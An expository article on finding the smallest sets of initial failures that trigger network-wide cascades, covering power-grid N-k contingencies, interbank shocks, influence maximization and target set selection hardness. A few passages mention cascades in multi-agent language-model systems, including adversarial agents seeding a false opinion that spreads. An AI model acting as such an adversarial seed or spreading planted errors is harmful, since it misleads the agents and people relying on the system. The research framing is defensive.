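# Searching for the smallest sets of failures that start network-wide cascades

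## What a trigger set is, and why checking every combination fails

A trigger set is a group of initial failures that brings down a whole network by starting a cascade, a sequence of failures or adoptions in which earlier steps cause later ones. The network may consist of power lines, banks, people who copy their friends, or AI agents that message one another. All of these are agent networks in the broad sense that each unit's behaviour depends on the units it is linked to. When a line in a power grid breaks, the flow it carried shifts at once to other lines. Some of these may then exceed their limits and disconnect, which shifts the flow again, until the grid settles or loses power. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, used a simple model of such overloads to show that losing a single node can be enough to collapse a large part of a network.

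Cascades among language-model agents travel through messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a simple case in which one agent makes an error, the next builds on it, and the error grows at each step until the final output is nonsense. Cascades can also start without a planted error. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, the totals became extreme and depended less and less on the songs' own appeal.

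Searching for trigger sets requires first defining system-wide failure as damage above a fixed level. Researchers set that level very differently. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues, 2019) counted a simulated blackout once the grid had shed 5% of its load, while *Target Set Selection parameterized by vertex cover and more* (2018) requires the cascade to reach every node. Small changes in the level can change the answer. *The N-k Problem in Power Grids* (Bienstock and Verma, 2009) gives the example of a grid in which losing a particular set of three lines can cut the demand served by 30%, but no set of three can cut it by 31%. An analyst who had set the level at 31% would call that grid safe against triple failures.

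Several fields arrived at this search separately, and each has its own term for a trigger set. In marketing, Domingos and Richardson asked which customers a firm should give free samples to so that word of mouth would reach the others. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos formulated this as a discrete optimisation problem in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2015, based on conference papers from 2003 and 2005), and later work calls the trigger set a seed set. Computer scientists who give each node a fixed threshold call it a target set, and mathematicians who study much the same process on grids call it a percolating set. Power engineers use the term N-k contingency for the simultaneous loss of k components out of N. The counterpart in finance is a shock. Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, looked for the smallest outside shock to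 44 European banks that would end in a given loss. A shock is an amount of loss rather than a set of components, so "smallest" here refers to the amount of outside loss. For language-model agents, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) treats the agents as nodes and their communication channels as links, and the trigger set consists of the adversarial nodes that seed a false opinion.

### Minimal and minimum

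A system might have ten AI agents, one coordinator and nine workers. Each worker accepts whatever the coordinator sends. The coordinator accepts a false claim only if at least three workers send it. System-wide failure means all ten agents repeat the claim. The coordinator alone is a trigger set. So are any three workers, because the coordinator accepts the claim from them and sends it to the other six. If only two workers send the claim, the coordinator doesn't accept it, so it spreads no further.

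A trigger set is minimal if none of its proper subsets is a trigger set. It is minimum if no other trigger set in the network has fewer members. The three workers form a minimal trigger set because all three are needed, but the minimum is the coordinator alone. The coordinator together with one worker is also a trigger set, but it is neither minimal nor minimum. This small network has 85 minimal trigger sets (the coordinator alone and 84 trios of workers) and one minimum.

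A minimal trigger set can be much larger than the smallest one. In one standard puzzle, sites on an n by n grid become infected once at least two of their neighbours are, and the smallest set that infects the entire grid has n sites. Morris, in *Minimal percolating sets in bootstrap percolation*, proved that some minimal sets have about 4n²/33 sites, and that none has more than (n + 2)²/6. On a large grid, then, a set can contain about 12% of all sites and still fail to infect the whole grid if any one of them is removed, although n well-chosen sites would be enough. A method that starts with a large trigger set and removes members until it can remove no more will therefore end at a minimal set, but that set may be much larger than the minimum.

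Minimal sets are still worth collecting. In the Polish grid model that Clarfeld and colleagues used, which has 2,896 lines and transformers, 540 pairs cause a blackout. Adding a third component to each pair gives up to 1.56 million triples. A list of minimal sets omits these triples, most of which presumably also cause a blackout but give an engineer no new information.

### Fewest seeds or most damage

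A seed is a node that fails or becomes active at the start. The covering question is how few seeds can produce a given amount of damage, and a smallest such set is called a minimum trigger set. The budget question is how much damage a given number of seeds, k, can do at most. Goyal, Bonchi and colleagues (2010) call these problems MINTSS and MAXINF in *Approximation Analysis of Influence Spread in Social Networks*. Bienstock and Verma pose the same two questions for power grids, where an imaginary attacker removes lines and an operator then adjusts generators and demand to limit the loss.

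Solving the budget question exactly for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the damage reaches the required level, also answers the covering question. But solving it for a single value of k can mislead badly. Bienstock and Verma imagine a grid where the best attack on two lines removes 5% of the power delivered and the best attack on three removes 50%. The ten agents behave the same way if the attacker can't reach the coordinator. Compromising two workers does no damage beyond those two, but compromising a third brings down everything. Bienstock and Verma prefer the covering question, partly because an operator can more easily say what loss is tolerable than how many lines an adversary could cut.

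If the spread involves chance, "reaches the level" needs a more exact definition. Goyal and colleagues require the expected damage to reach the level. *Minimizing Seed Set Selection with Probabilistic Coverage Guarantee in a Social Network* (2014) instead defines the problem as finding the fewest seeds that reach the level with a required probability. Suppose one seed set takes down all 100 nodes half of the time and hardly any otherwise, while another takes down exactly 50 every time. Their expected damage is about the same, but only the first set can reach a level of 60 nodes, which it does half of the time.

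Both questions are NP-hard in the standard models of social influence. No known method solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### Monotone cascades

A cascade is monotone if adding a seed never reduces the final damage. If f(S) is the final damage from seed set S, then f(S) ≤ f(T) whenever T contains S. The usual models of social influence are monotone because they are built so that a person's tendency to adopt something never falls as more friends adopt it.

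When failures spread through overloads, adding a failure to a trigger set can prevent the cascade. Suppose the loss of one line pushes its flow onto a second line, which overloads and takes a region down with it. If the factory that drew most of the power drops off at the same moment, little flow remains to shift and the second line survives. Motter proposed using this effect as a defence in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*. In the paper's simulations, deliberately removing lightly loaded nodes right after an attack left about 60% of the network in one piece instead of 6%.

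A search can skip many simulations if the cascade is monotone. Every set that contains a trigger set is then itself a trigger set, and every subset of a harmless set is harmless, so one simulation showing that 20 components can fail together harmlessly clears all 190 pairs among them. Checking that a trigger set is minimal also takes few simulations. A trigger set of ten components has 1,022 smaller non-empty subsets, but ten simulations are enough, each leaving out a different component, because every smaller subset lies inside one of the ten sets tested. Without monotonicity, a harmless large set may still contain trigger sets, and proving that the ten-component set is minimal can take all 1,022 simulations.

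### Counting the combinations

The obvious way to find a minimum trigger set is to test every single component, then every pair, then every triple, and stop at the first system-wide failure. This always gives the right answer for the model in use. The trouble is the number of tests. A network of N components has N(N − 1)/2 pairs; multiplying by (N − 2)/3 gives the triples, and by (N − 3)/4 again the quadruples. For 1,000 components and one simulation a second:

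| Components that fail together | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | about 6 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 5.3 years |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | about 1,300 years |
| 5 | 8,250,291,250,200 | about 260,000 years |

Faster computing makes roughly one more set size feasible. A thousand machines would finish the quadruples in about 16 months but would need some 260 years for sets of five. Larger networks have more combinations to check, and each simulation takes longer. Doubling N multiplies the triples by about eight and the quadruples by about sixteen. Clarfeld and colleagues ran search trials of several simulations each, which averaged 2.35 seconds per trial on the Polish model and 9.5 seconds on a model of the western United States with 12,706 lines and transformers.

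This is still true in power engineering. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) notes that even accelerated models become impractical on large systems if they must score every combination, and that the quick rankings engineers use to shorten the list may drop the worst combinations.

Random guessing does no better, because dangerous combinations are so rare. In the Polish model, the 540 dangerous pairs are about one in every 7,800 pairs. In the western US model, Clarfeld and colleagues found 564 among 80,714,865 pairs, or one in 143,000. For the western model, they could only estimate the number of minimal triples, at 200,000 to 290,000, which is less than one in a million of all triples. Testing smaller combinations gives no direct warning either. In a minimal trigger set of three, each member and each pair is harmless by definition, so an engineer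 who has cleared every single and double failure may have no sign that the set exists.

Single lines are easy to enumerate. Bienstock and Verma consider attacks on two to five lines both relevant and difficult to find. They report that the problem tends to become easier at larger sizes, such as eight lines, possibly because many solutions exist by then.

### The smallest set is not always the likeliest

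A larger trigger set can be more likely to occur than a minimum one if its components fail more often. Suppose one trigger set has two components, each of which fails with probability 0.001 in a given period, and another has three, each of which fails with probability 0.05. If the failures are independent, the probability that all the components fail in that period is 0.000001 for the first set and 0.000125 for the second, which makes the larger set 125 times as likely.

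A trigger set's size is a fair guide to its likelihood only when all components are about equally reliable and fail independently. Clarfeld and colleagues first assumed this, with each component out for about an hour a year, so its chance of being out at any moment was roughly 0.0001. The Polish model has an estimated 64,000 dangerous triples, about 120 times the number of dangerous pairs. But the components of a given triple are about ten thousand times less likely to be out together than those of a given pair, so triples account for less than 1% of the risk (probability times load lost). When the simulation made nearby components more likely to fail together, as they might in a storm, the triples' share of the risk rose to about 9% at the strongest correlation tested. In the western US model, their share rose from 3–5% to 16–24%.

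Sets of equal size are not equally likely either. *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs* (Zhou, Dobson and Wang, 2022) analyzes 14 years of outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a transmission operator in the north-western United States. The network's 528 lines form 139,128 pairs, but only 2,116 of these (1.5%) consist of lines that meet at the same bus (a connection point, here a substation). Those pairs accounted for 317 of the 392 recorded double outages (81%). On average, lines that share a bus failed together about 270 times as often as lines that don't. The records cover initial outages, whether or not a blackout followed, so they show which combinations are likely but not which are dangerous. The paper proposes using the likely combinations in cascade simulations to estimate risk better.

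Searching for small sets is still useful when a deliberate attacker chooses the failures, because the size of the minimum set is the fewest failures any attacker would need to cause. Finding such a set reliably requires knowledge of the network. The attacker in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* does not know which agents talk to each other, so it would find a minimum set only by luck. The number of components is also only a rough measure of effort. In 2013 gunmen shot 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, all at one site, which was surely easier than cutting a few lines in different states. Goyal and colleagues account for such differences by giving each node its own cost and minimising the total.

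The sets a search finds also overlap, which makes them useful for protection even when each one is improbable. In the Polish model, eight of the ten components most common in dangerous pairs are also among the ten most common in dangerous triples, and these recurring components account for 44% of the pairs and 24% of the triples found. Clarfeld and colleagues cite earlier work on the same grid in which planning generation as if the three riskiest components could carry only half their rated flow cut the blackout risk dramatically for a modest rise in operating costs. Grigat and Caccioli similarly ranked the 44 banks by their part in the smallest shocks. When they added 5% to the system's total capital and distributed the extra according to this ranking, the banking system became more robust.

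## Influence maximization: when each added seed helps less

Small trigger sets are easier to find when each seed causes some of the damage on its own. In the earlier ten-agent example, however, two compromised workers damage only themselves, and adding a third brings down the rest.

Much of the research on social influence assumes the opposite pattern, in which a seed adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Mathematicians call a damage function with this property submodular. If f(S) is the final damage from seed set S, T is a set that contains S, and v is a node outside T, then

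f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T).

When each added seed helps less, a set can never do more damage than the sum of what its members do alone. If three nodes together take down 40% of a network, at least one must take down 13.3% or more by itself. The damage from single failures therefore gives warning of dangerous combinations, and a search can build a good set one seed at a time.

### The marketing problem

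Domingos and Richardson, in *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), argued that a firm deciding whom to offer a discount should consider a customer's network value as well as her own purchases. Network value is the expected profit from the people she persuades, the people they persuade, and so on. A customer who buys little may be worth a discount if others follow her, and a discount is wasted on someone whose friends would have persuaded her to buy anyway.

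Domingos and Richardson's model gave each person a probability of buying that depended on which neighbours bought, and they built the network from a database of 2.8 million film ratings by 72,916 users. There were too many combinations of customers to try them all, so they used three shortcuts. The most thorough repeatedly added the customer who raised expected profit the most, until no addition raised it. They did not prove how close this came to the best plan. Their later paper, *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, used a linear model that needed far less computation, because the best plan could be found by solving a system of linear equations.

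Kempe and colleagues modeled how adoption spreads step by step. They asked which set of a fixed number of seeds does the most damage, measured as the expected number of active nodes. They showed that in two widely used models, repeatedly adding the seed that most increases this number is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the maximum possible damage.

### Two models of spread

In the independent cascade model, each link from one node to another has a fixed probability. The process starts with the seeds active. In the step after a node becomes active, it has one chance to activate each inactive neighbour, and it succeeds with the probability of its link to that neighbour. Active nodes stay active, and the process ends when a step produces no new activations.

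Suppose an inactive node has two active neighbours, and each independently activates it with probability 0.3. Both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the node becomes active with probability 0.51. With one neighbour the probability would be 0.3, so the second adds only 0.21. A third would add about 0.15.

In the linear threshold model, each of a node's neighbours has a weight, and these weights add up to at most 1. Each node also gets a threshold, chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before the spread starts. The spread is then deterministic, and an inactive node becomes active as soon as the total weight of its active neighbours reaches its threshold.

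If two neighbours of a node each have a weight of 0.3, one is enough to activate it when its threshold is at most 0.3, and both are needed when the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.6. The second neighbour therefore adds 0.3 to the probability of activation, the same as the first. Gains shrink across the network, though, because different seeds reach many of the same nodes. Thresholds are drawn at random because people's real thresholds are unknown. The guarantee for greedy selection depends on this randomness and fails when thresholds are fixed.

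### Flipping the coins in advance

To prove that expected damage is submodular in the independent cascade model, Kempe and colleagues flip a coin for every link before the cascade starts, to decide whether that link would pass it on. The timing makes no difference because each link gets at most one chance to do so. If the flip succeeds, the link is live; otherwise it is blocked. A node then ends up active exactly when a path of live links leads to it from some seed.

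For one fixed set of coin flips, damage is the number of nodes the seeds can reach. A new seed adds the nodes that it can reach and the existing seeds cannot. If more seeds are added to the existing ones first, they still reach every node they reached before, and possibly others, so the new seed adds the same number of nodes or fewer. Damage is therefore submodular for every outcome of the coin flips. Expected damage is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and averaging preserves submodularity, so expected damage is submodular too.

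The linear threshold model needs a different argument, because damage may not be submodular once the thresholds are known. If the node with two neighbours of weight 0.3 has a threshold of 0.5, one active neighbour isn't enough to activate it, but two are. Kempe and colleagues instead let each node choose at most one incoming link as live, with a probability equal to that link's weight. The node chooses the first neighbour with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.4. It becomes active if the neighbour it chose is active, so its probability of activation is again 0.3 with one active neighbour and 0.6 with two. They proved that this procedure gives every final set of active nodes the same probability as the original model. Damage is again a count of reachable nodes, so the rest of the proof still applies.

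### Greedy selection

Greedy selection starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the node that raises expected damage the most. In the following example, each of three candidate seeds is certain to reach some of six numbered nodes, and only the numbered nodes count as damage.

| Candidate | Nodes it reaches | Gain as first seed | Gain once a is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | – |
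| b | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 |

With two seeds, greedy selection picks a and then either b or c, reaching five nodes. The best pair is b and c, which reach all six. Candidate a reaches the most nodes on its own, but those nodes largely overlap with the ones b and c reach.

To bound the loss from such mistakes, Kempe and colleagues relied on a theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. For the proof, suppose the best k seeds do damage V, and greedy selection has so far reached damage D. Adding all k of the best seeds to the current set would raise the damage to at least V, because the function is monotone. Because it is also submodular, the gains from adding those seeds separately sum to at least V − D. At least one of them must therefore add (V − D)/k or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as much.

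Each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × V, which is less than V/e, or about 37% of V. The greedy seeds therefore cause at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the most damage that k seeds can cause. The bound is higher for small sets, at 75% for two seeds and about 65% for ten.

*Influence Maximization in Undirected Networks*, by Khanna and Lucier, gives an example in which two greedy seeds achieve exactly 75% of the best possible total. A node with no value of its own can activate each of two nodes worth 1 with probability 1/2. All three nodes have an expected value of 1 as first seed, so greedy selection may take the zero-value node. The second seed then brings the total to 1.5, whereas the two valuable nodes together are worth 2. If the links work in both directions, each valuable node can also activate the other through the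 zero-value node with probability 1/4. Its value as first seed rises to 1.25, so greedy selection picks a valuable node first. Khanna and Lucier proved that greedy selection beats 1 − 1/e by some constant in every undirected network under the independent cascade model, but they did not try to optimize that constant.

Kempe and colleagues proved that, in the independent cascade model on directed networks, it is NP-hard to find seeds guaranteed to achieve more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum. Newer methods, including those from 2025 and 2026, can be faster or do better on particular networks, but unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than that fraction on every directed network.

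The guarantee also limits how large a cascade an analyst can have missed. If greedy selection finds ten nodes whose failure takes down 200 nodes on average, no other ten can take down more than about 316 on average. Without submodularity, failing to find a larger cascade doesn't limit how large one could be.

### Greedy selection against simpler rankings

Kempe and colleagues compared greedy selection with simpler methods on a network of 10,748 physicists, in which about 53,000 pairs had written papers together. Pairs with more joint papers had stronger ties. The simpler methods chose the physicists with the most links, those with the shortest average distance to everyone else, or physicists at random. The researchers tested sets of 1 to 30 seeds and ran 10,000 simulations for each set.

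In the linear threshold model, greedy selection activated about 18% more nodes than choosing seeds by number of links and over 40% more than choosing them by distance. The best-connected physicists often cluster together, so seeding all of them repeatedly reaches the same people. Results were similar in a version of the independent cascade model where any single link was less likely to activate a well-connected person.

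The results changed when every link had the same probability. At 1%, a seed activated only about three other physicists on average, but at 10%, one well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network. Adding more central physicists as seeds then made almost no difference, because the first seed would probably have activated them anyway. With more than 12 seeds, even choosing at random beat both rankings, because it sometimes picked people the first seed was unlikely to reach. At 10%, a single seed would be enough if system-wide failure meant an expected 2,000 active nodes, but even the 30 best-connected physicists would fall short if it meant 3,000.

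The network was too large to compute the best seed set, so the experiment shows that greedy selection beats common rankings but not how close it comes to that optimum. The link probabilities were also simple assumptions rather than measurements of how physicists influence one another.

### Fewest seeds for a given amount of damage

Greedy selection can also address the covering question if it keeps adding seeds until damage reaches the required level. To reach all six nodes in the example, it selects a, b and c, although b and c would be enough. Removing redundant seeds afterwards drops a here, but it doesn't always produce a minimum set.

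The gap argument also gives an upper bound on the number of seeds greedy selection needs. If k is the minimum number of seeds that reach level L, each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after t steps the gap is at most L × e^(−t/k). Goyal and colleagues allow the search to stop a small amount s below L, and greedy selection then needs at most 1 + ln(L/s) times the minimum number of seeds. For a level of 1,000 nodes and an allowed shortfall of 10, this factor is about 5.6.

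The allowance matters because expected damage can come ever closer to the level without reaching it. When damage is always a whole number, as in the example, a shortfall of less than one node must be zero. For this case, Wolsey proved in 1982 that greedy selection needs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the minimum number of seeds, where d is the most damage any single seed does. This sum grows roughly like the logarithm of d. In the example d is 4, so the limit is about 2.08 times the minimum, and greedy selection used 1.5 times the minimum.

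Even a factor of 5.6 gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest set. If greedy selection needs 50 seeds to come within 10 of an expected 1,000 failures, any set that reaches the full 1,000 must have at least nine seeds. A defender can use this bound without finding the smallest set, provided the model is right and the damage estimates are accurate.

These guarantees apply to expected damage, not to the probability that damage reaches the level, which need not be submodular even when damage is. In the example, neither b nor c alone can reach all six nodes, so adding c to the empty set leaves the probability at zero, while adding c to b raises it from zero to one. The same argument therefore doesn't apply to a search for the fewest seeds that reach a level with, say, 90% probability.

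### Estimating expected damage

Greedy selection has to compare the expected damage of many seed sets. Chen, Wang and Wang (2010) proved in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks* that computing even one of these values exactly is #P-hard in the independent cascade model. #P is a class of counting problems, and counting the solutions to a problem is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

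The proof shows that a fast exact method for computing expected damage would also solve a counting problem already known to be hard. The problem is to count the possible selections of links in a directed network that let node s reach node t. If every link has a probability of 1/2, all selections are equally likely. Attaching a new node to t through a link that always works raises the expected damage from seed s by the probability that s reaches t, because the new node becomes active exactly when t does. Computing the expected damage with and without the new node therefore gives this probability, and multiplying it by the number of possible selections gives the count.

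Simulation avoids this obstacle because greedy selection only needs good estimates. Estimation error slightly weakens the guarantee, to 1 − 1/e − ε, and more simulations make ε smaller. But the plain method is slow. For the network of physicists, choosing one new seed takes about 107 million simulations if every candidate is tested 10,000 times.

Submodularity removes much of this work because a candidate's gain never rises as the seed set grows, so its gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on its gain now. Leskovec and colleagues used this to skip every candidate whose old gain was already below the best new one, which made the search up to 700 times faster. Even with such improvements, Chen and colleagues reported that choosing 50 seeds took hours in a network of 15,000 nodes and 31,000 links, and they considered networks with more than 500,000 links infeasible. Their method followed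 only the most probable path between each pair of nodes and ignored paths that were very unlikely to carry the cascade. It finished within seconds on networks where greedy selection took hours or days, and its seeds spread the cascade almost as widely. However, the 63% guarantee applies only to this simplified model of the cascade.

*Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues, 2012) introduced an algorithm that keeps the guarantee by working backwards. It picks a random node and follows links backwards from it, keeping each link with its own probability and recording every node it finds, rather than simulating the spread from each possible seed. The recorded nodes, now called a reverse-reachable set, are the seeds that would have reached the starting node. After many repetitions, the share of sets that contain a particular node, multiplied by the number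 of nodes in the network, estimates the expected damage from seeding that node.

In the six-node example, the sets traced back from nodes 1 and 2 contain a and b, those from nodes 3 and 4 contain a and c, the set from node 5 contains only b, and the set from node 6 contains only c. Candidate a appears in four of the six sets, and b and c appear in three each, which matches the number of nodes each candidate reaches. To choose several seeds, the algorithm picks the node that appears in the most sets, discards those sets, and repeats. Discarding them accounts for overlap, so the algorithm doesn't need new simulations to choose the next seed.

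The algorithm limits the total sampling work rather than the number of sets. Large sets take longer to build, but they occur when some nodes are very influential, and fewer samples are then needed to identify those nodes. The total time is at most proportional to (m + n) × k × log n / ε² for n nodes, m links and k seeds. Earlier methods with a constant-factor guarantee took time at least proportional to m × n × k. Doubling both the nodes and the links roughly doubles the new running time but quadruples the old one. A single run succeeds with probability 3/5. Failures can be detected, so the algorithm can be rerun when it fails, and five independent runs have about a 99% chance of at least one success.

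Later algorithms made the idea practical by reducing the number of samples. Tang, Xiao and Shi published TIM in 2014 and its successor IMM a year later. They reported that TIM took less than an hour on an ordinary machine to choose 50 seeds in a network of 41.6 million nodes and 1.4 billion links. They set ε to 0.2 for this run, so the guarantee was only about 43% of the optimum.

### Which local rules keep the property

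The two standard models are special cases of a general threshold model, in which every node has a rule that turns the set of its active neighbours into a number between 0 and 1. The node becomes active once this number reaches its random threshold. Kempe and colleagues conjectured that if the rule at every node is monotone and submodular, so is the expected damage across the whole network. Mossel and Roch proved this in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (2009) for thresholds drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and for rules that give zero when no neighbour is active. An analyst can therefore check each node's rule separately instead of comparing the damage from every pair of seed sets.

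The theorem covers cases that the live-edge argument doesn't. Suppose a node has three neighbours, each with a weight of 0.5, and the rule adds the weights of the active ones but caps the total at 1. The three weights sum to 1.5, so they can't be the probabilities of choosing a single live link. The theorem still applies, because the rule gives 0.5, 1 and 1 for one, two and three active neighbours, and the gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 never increase. It doesn't apply to a rule that gives 0.1 for one active neighbour and 0.5 for two, because the second neighbour adds four times as much as the first. People who believe a rumour only after hearing it from a second source may behave this way.

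The proof is difficult mainly because two seed sets combined may activate a node that neither would activate alone. Mossel and Roch compare a cascade from set A with one from set B, and need the two together to account for every node that the combined set activates. If both cascades use the same thresholds, they tend to activate the same nodes and may miss some. In the last stage of the comparison, the second cascade therefore uses 1 minus each threshold. These reversed thresholds have the same distribution as the originals, but the two cascades now tend to activate different nodes and so cover more between them.

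Their theorem also holds when damage is any monotone, submodular function of the final set of active nodes, such as a total in which a hospital counts for more than a house. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Higher order monotonicity and submodularity of influence in social networks*, extended the question to a series of stricter conditions on how gains change. They conjectured that if any one of these conditions holds at every node, it also holds for the whole network, and proved this for networks without directed cycles.

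Nodes that can recover fit into the same framework if they draw a new threshold at every step. Kempe and colleagues make a separate copy of each node for every time step and link each copy to the neighbours' copies from the step before. A node recovers when a later copy is inactive, so no copy ever has to switch back. A network of 1,000 nodes followed for 50 steps becomes one of 50,000 nodes. Damage is the total time that nodes spend active. Kempe and colleagues note that this approach covers certain probabilistic models of cascading failures in power grids. It does not cover overload models like Motter's, which are not even monotone.

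## Fixed thresholds: when only combinations work

Many real thresholds are closer to fixed rules than to the random draws on which the greedy guarantee depends.

Target set selection is the search for a minimum trigger set when every threshold is known and system-wide failure means that all nodes become active. Each node v has a whole-number threshold t(v) and becomes permanently active once at least t(v) of its neighbours are active. The ten-agent network is an instance with a threshold of 3 for the coordinator and 1 for each worker. Terminology varies. *Intervention problems in the Linear Threshold Model* (2026), for example, treats target set selection as a special case of the linear threshold model, although target set selection has fixed thresholds.

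### How greedy selection fails

In a complete network of 100 nodes, every node is linked to every other. If each node has a threshold of 2, one seed activates no other nodes, but any two seeds activate all the rest. The first seed adds one active node and the second adds 99, so damage is not submodular.

When thresholds are random, as in the linear threshold model, even a single seed can activate other nodes, because some nodes draw a threshold low enough for one active neighbour to tip them. On the same network, with all links weighted equally, one seed activates about 13 nodes on average (including itself) and a second adds about 11.

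With fixed thresholds, all 100 nodes tie in the first greedy step. The tie doesn't matter here because any second seed completes the cascade, but it can make greedy selection much worse in other networks. Suppose a network of 1,000 nodes has two hubs, each linked to the other 998 nodes, and no other links. The ordinary nodes have a threshold of 2 and each hub has a threshold of 998. The two hubs together activate the whole network, and no other pair activates any additional node. All the nodes therefore tie again, and greedy selection picks at random until it hits a hub, which takes about 334 picks on average. The next pick is the other hub.

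Either choosing the best-connected nodes or removing redundant seeds at the end would solve the problem on this network. But neither works on every network, and there is strong evidence that no efficient method does.

### What the hardness results exclude

In 2009 Ning Chen proved that the minimum target set is hard even to approximate. For any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set within a factor of 2^(log^(1−ε) n) of the minimum, where n is the number of nodes, unless all NP problems have algorithms only slightly slower than polynomial. This factor eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n, so the logarithmic guarantee for submodular damage has no counterpart here. The result still holds if every node has a limited number of links and a threshold of 1 or 2, if each node fails once half of its neighbours have failed, or if the cascade only has to reach a fixed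 fraction of the network.

In *Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations* (2019), Feige and Kogan proved the same for networks where every node has exactly three links and a threshold of 1 or 2, assuming only that P ≠ NP. The difficulty comes from mixing the two thresholds. If every threshold is 1, one seed in each connected part is enough, and if every threshold is 2, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the minimum. For general networks, the best guarantee they knew of was a factor of order n/log n, barely better than seeding every node. They left open whether any efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of n^δ for some δ below 1.

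Finding the most damage that a fixed budget of k seeds can do is no easier. *Combinatorial Model and Bounds for Target Set Selection* cites a proof by Kempe and colleagues that, with fixed thresholds, approximating this maximum within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard. Any k seeds activate at least themselves, which already gives a factor of n/k, so an efficient algorithm can guarantee little better.

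Finding a trigger set appears to be hard even when the smallest one has very few nodes. Testing every set of k nodes takes roughly n^k simulations. A fixed-parameter algorithm would take time f(k) × n^c, where f can be any computable function but the exponent c is the same for every k. *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations* (Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues, 2014) shows that if the minimum is k, no such algorithm can guarantee a set of at most ρ(k) × k seeds, for any computable function ρ, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[P] are equal. Most researchers believe they are different, in which case even 2^k times the minimum can't be guaranteed. This remains true if no threshold exceeds 2 or if every node fails only once half of its neighbours have.

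The proof turns a logic circuit of AND and OR gates into a network. Finding the fewest inputs to turn on so that the circuit's output switches on is already known to be hard in this sense. Each input and gate becomes a node. An OR gate gets a threshold of 1, and an AND gate with d inputs gets a threshold of d, so it becomes active only when all d inputs are active.

Activation has to travel one way through a circuit, but the network's links work in both directions. Bazgan and colleagues therefore replace each connection from u to v with a ring of four extra nodes, a device from Chen's proof. Node u activates the first ring node, which activates the two beside it. Those two together activate the fourth, which is linked to v and has a threshold of 2, so it activates only when at least two of its neighbours are active. Activation can't travel back from v to u because v is only one of the fourth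 node's neighbours.

Once the output is on, links from it back to the inputs activate everything else. To prevent shortcuts, the construction uses more copies of the gates than there are inputs, so a small seed set always leaves at least one copy without a seed. The minimum target set is therefore the same size as the smallest set of inputs that switches on the circuit. Networks with fixed thresholds are hard to search because they can encode any such circuit.

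### Networks where the search is feasible

On a tree, a search can start at the outermost nodes and work inwards to a chosen root, counting how many of each node's children are already active. If the count reaches the node's threshold, the node becomes active without being a seed. If the count is one short, the node's parent can activate it later. If it is short by more than one, the parent isn't enough, so the node has to be a seed. The root has no parent, so it must be a seed if its count is short at all. With the coordinator as root, all nine workers are one short, so none is active when the search reaches the coordinator, which becomes the only seed.

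In a complete network, every inactive node has the same active neighbours, so the best seeds are the nodes with the highest thresholds. Suppose five nodes have thresholds 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Seeding one node with threshold 4 activates the node with threshold 1, and then the cascade stops with two active nodes. Seeding both nodes with threshold 4 activates the node with threshold 1 and then the remaining two. *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (Chiang, Huang and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for networks of complete groups and rings joined at single nodes, which takes time proportional to the size of the network.

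Many other networks only loosely resemble trees. Treewidth measures how loosely, and is 1 for a tree and higher for more tangled networks. In *Treewidth Governs the Complexity of Target Set Selection*, Ben-Zwi, Hermelin and colleagues gave an exact algorithm that takes n^O(w) time on a network with n nodes and treewidth w. It cuts the network into pieces that meet at small sets of boundary nodes, solves each piece separately and then combines the solutions. Since a boundary node may have active neighbours on each side of a cut, the algorithm stores a best solution for every way of splitting the node's threshold between the sides and every order in which the boundary nodes could become active. Without the order, it could combine a solution in which boundary node A must activate before B with one in which B must activate before A, and neither node would activate.

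For a boundary of three nodes in a network of 1,000, there can be about 27 billion such entries. If no threshold exceeds 2, there are at most 729. Large networks are therefore manageable when thresholds and treewidth are both low, but low thresholds alone are not enough. Ben-Zwi and colleagues also proved, under a standard assumption, that no algorithm can reduce the exponent much below √w. *The Parameterized Complexity of Problems on Outer k-Planar Graphs* (2026) gives a fixed-parameter algorithm for networks that can be drawn with all nodes on a circle and no link crossing more than k others.

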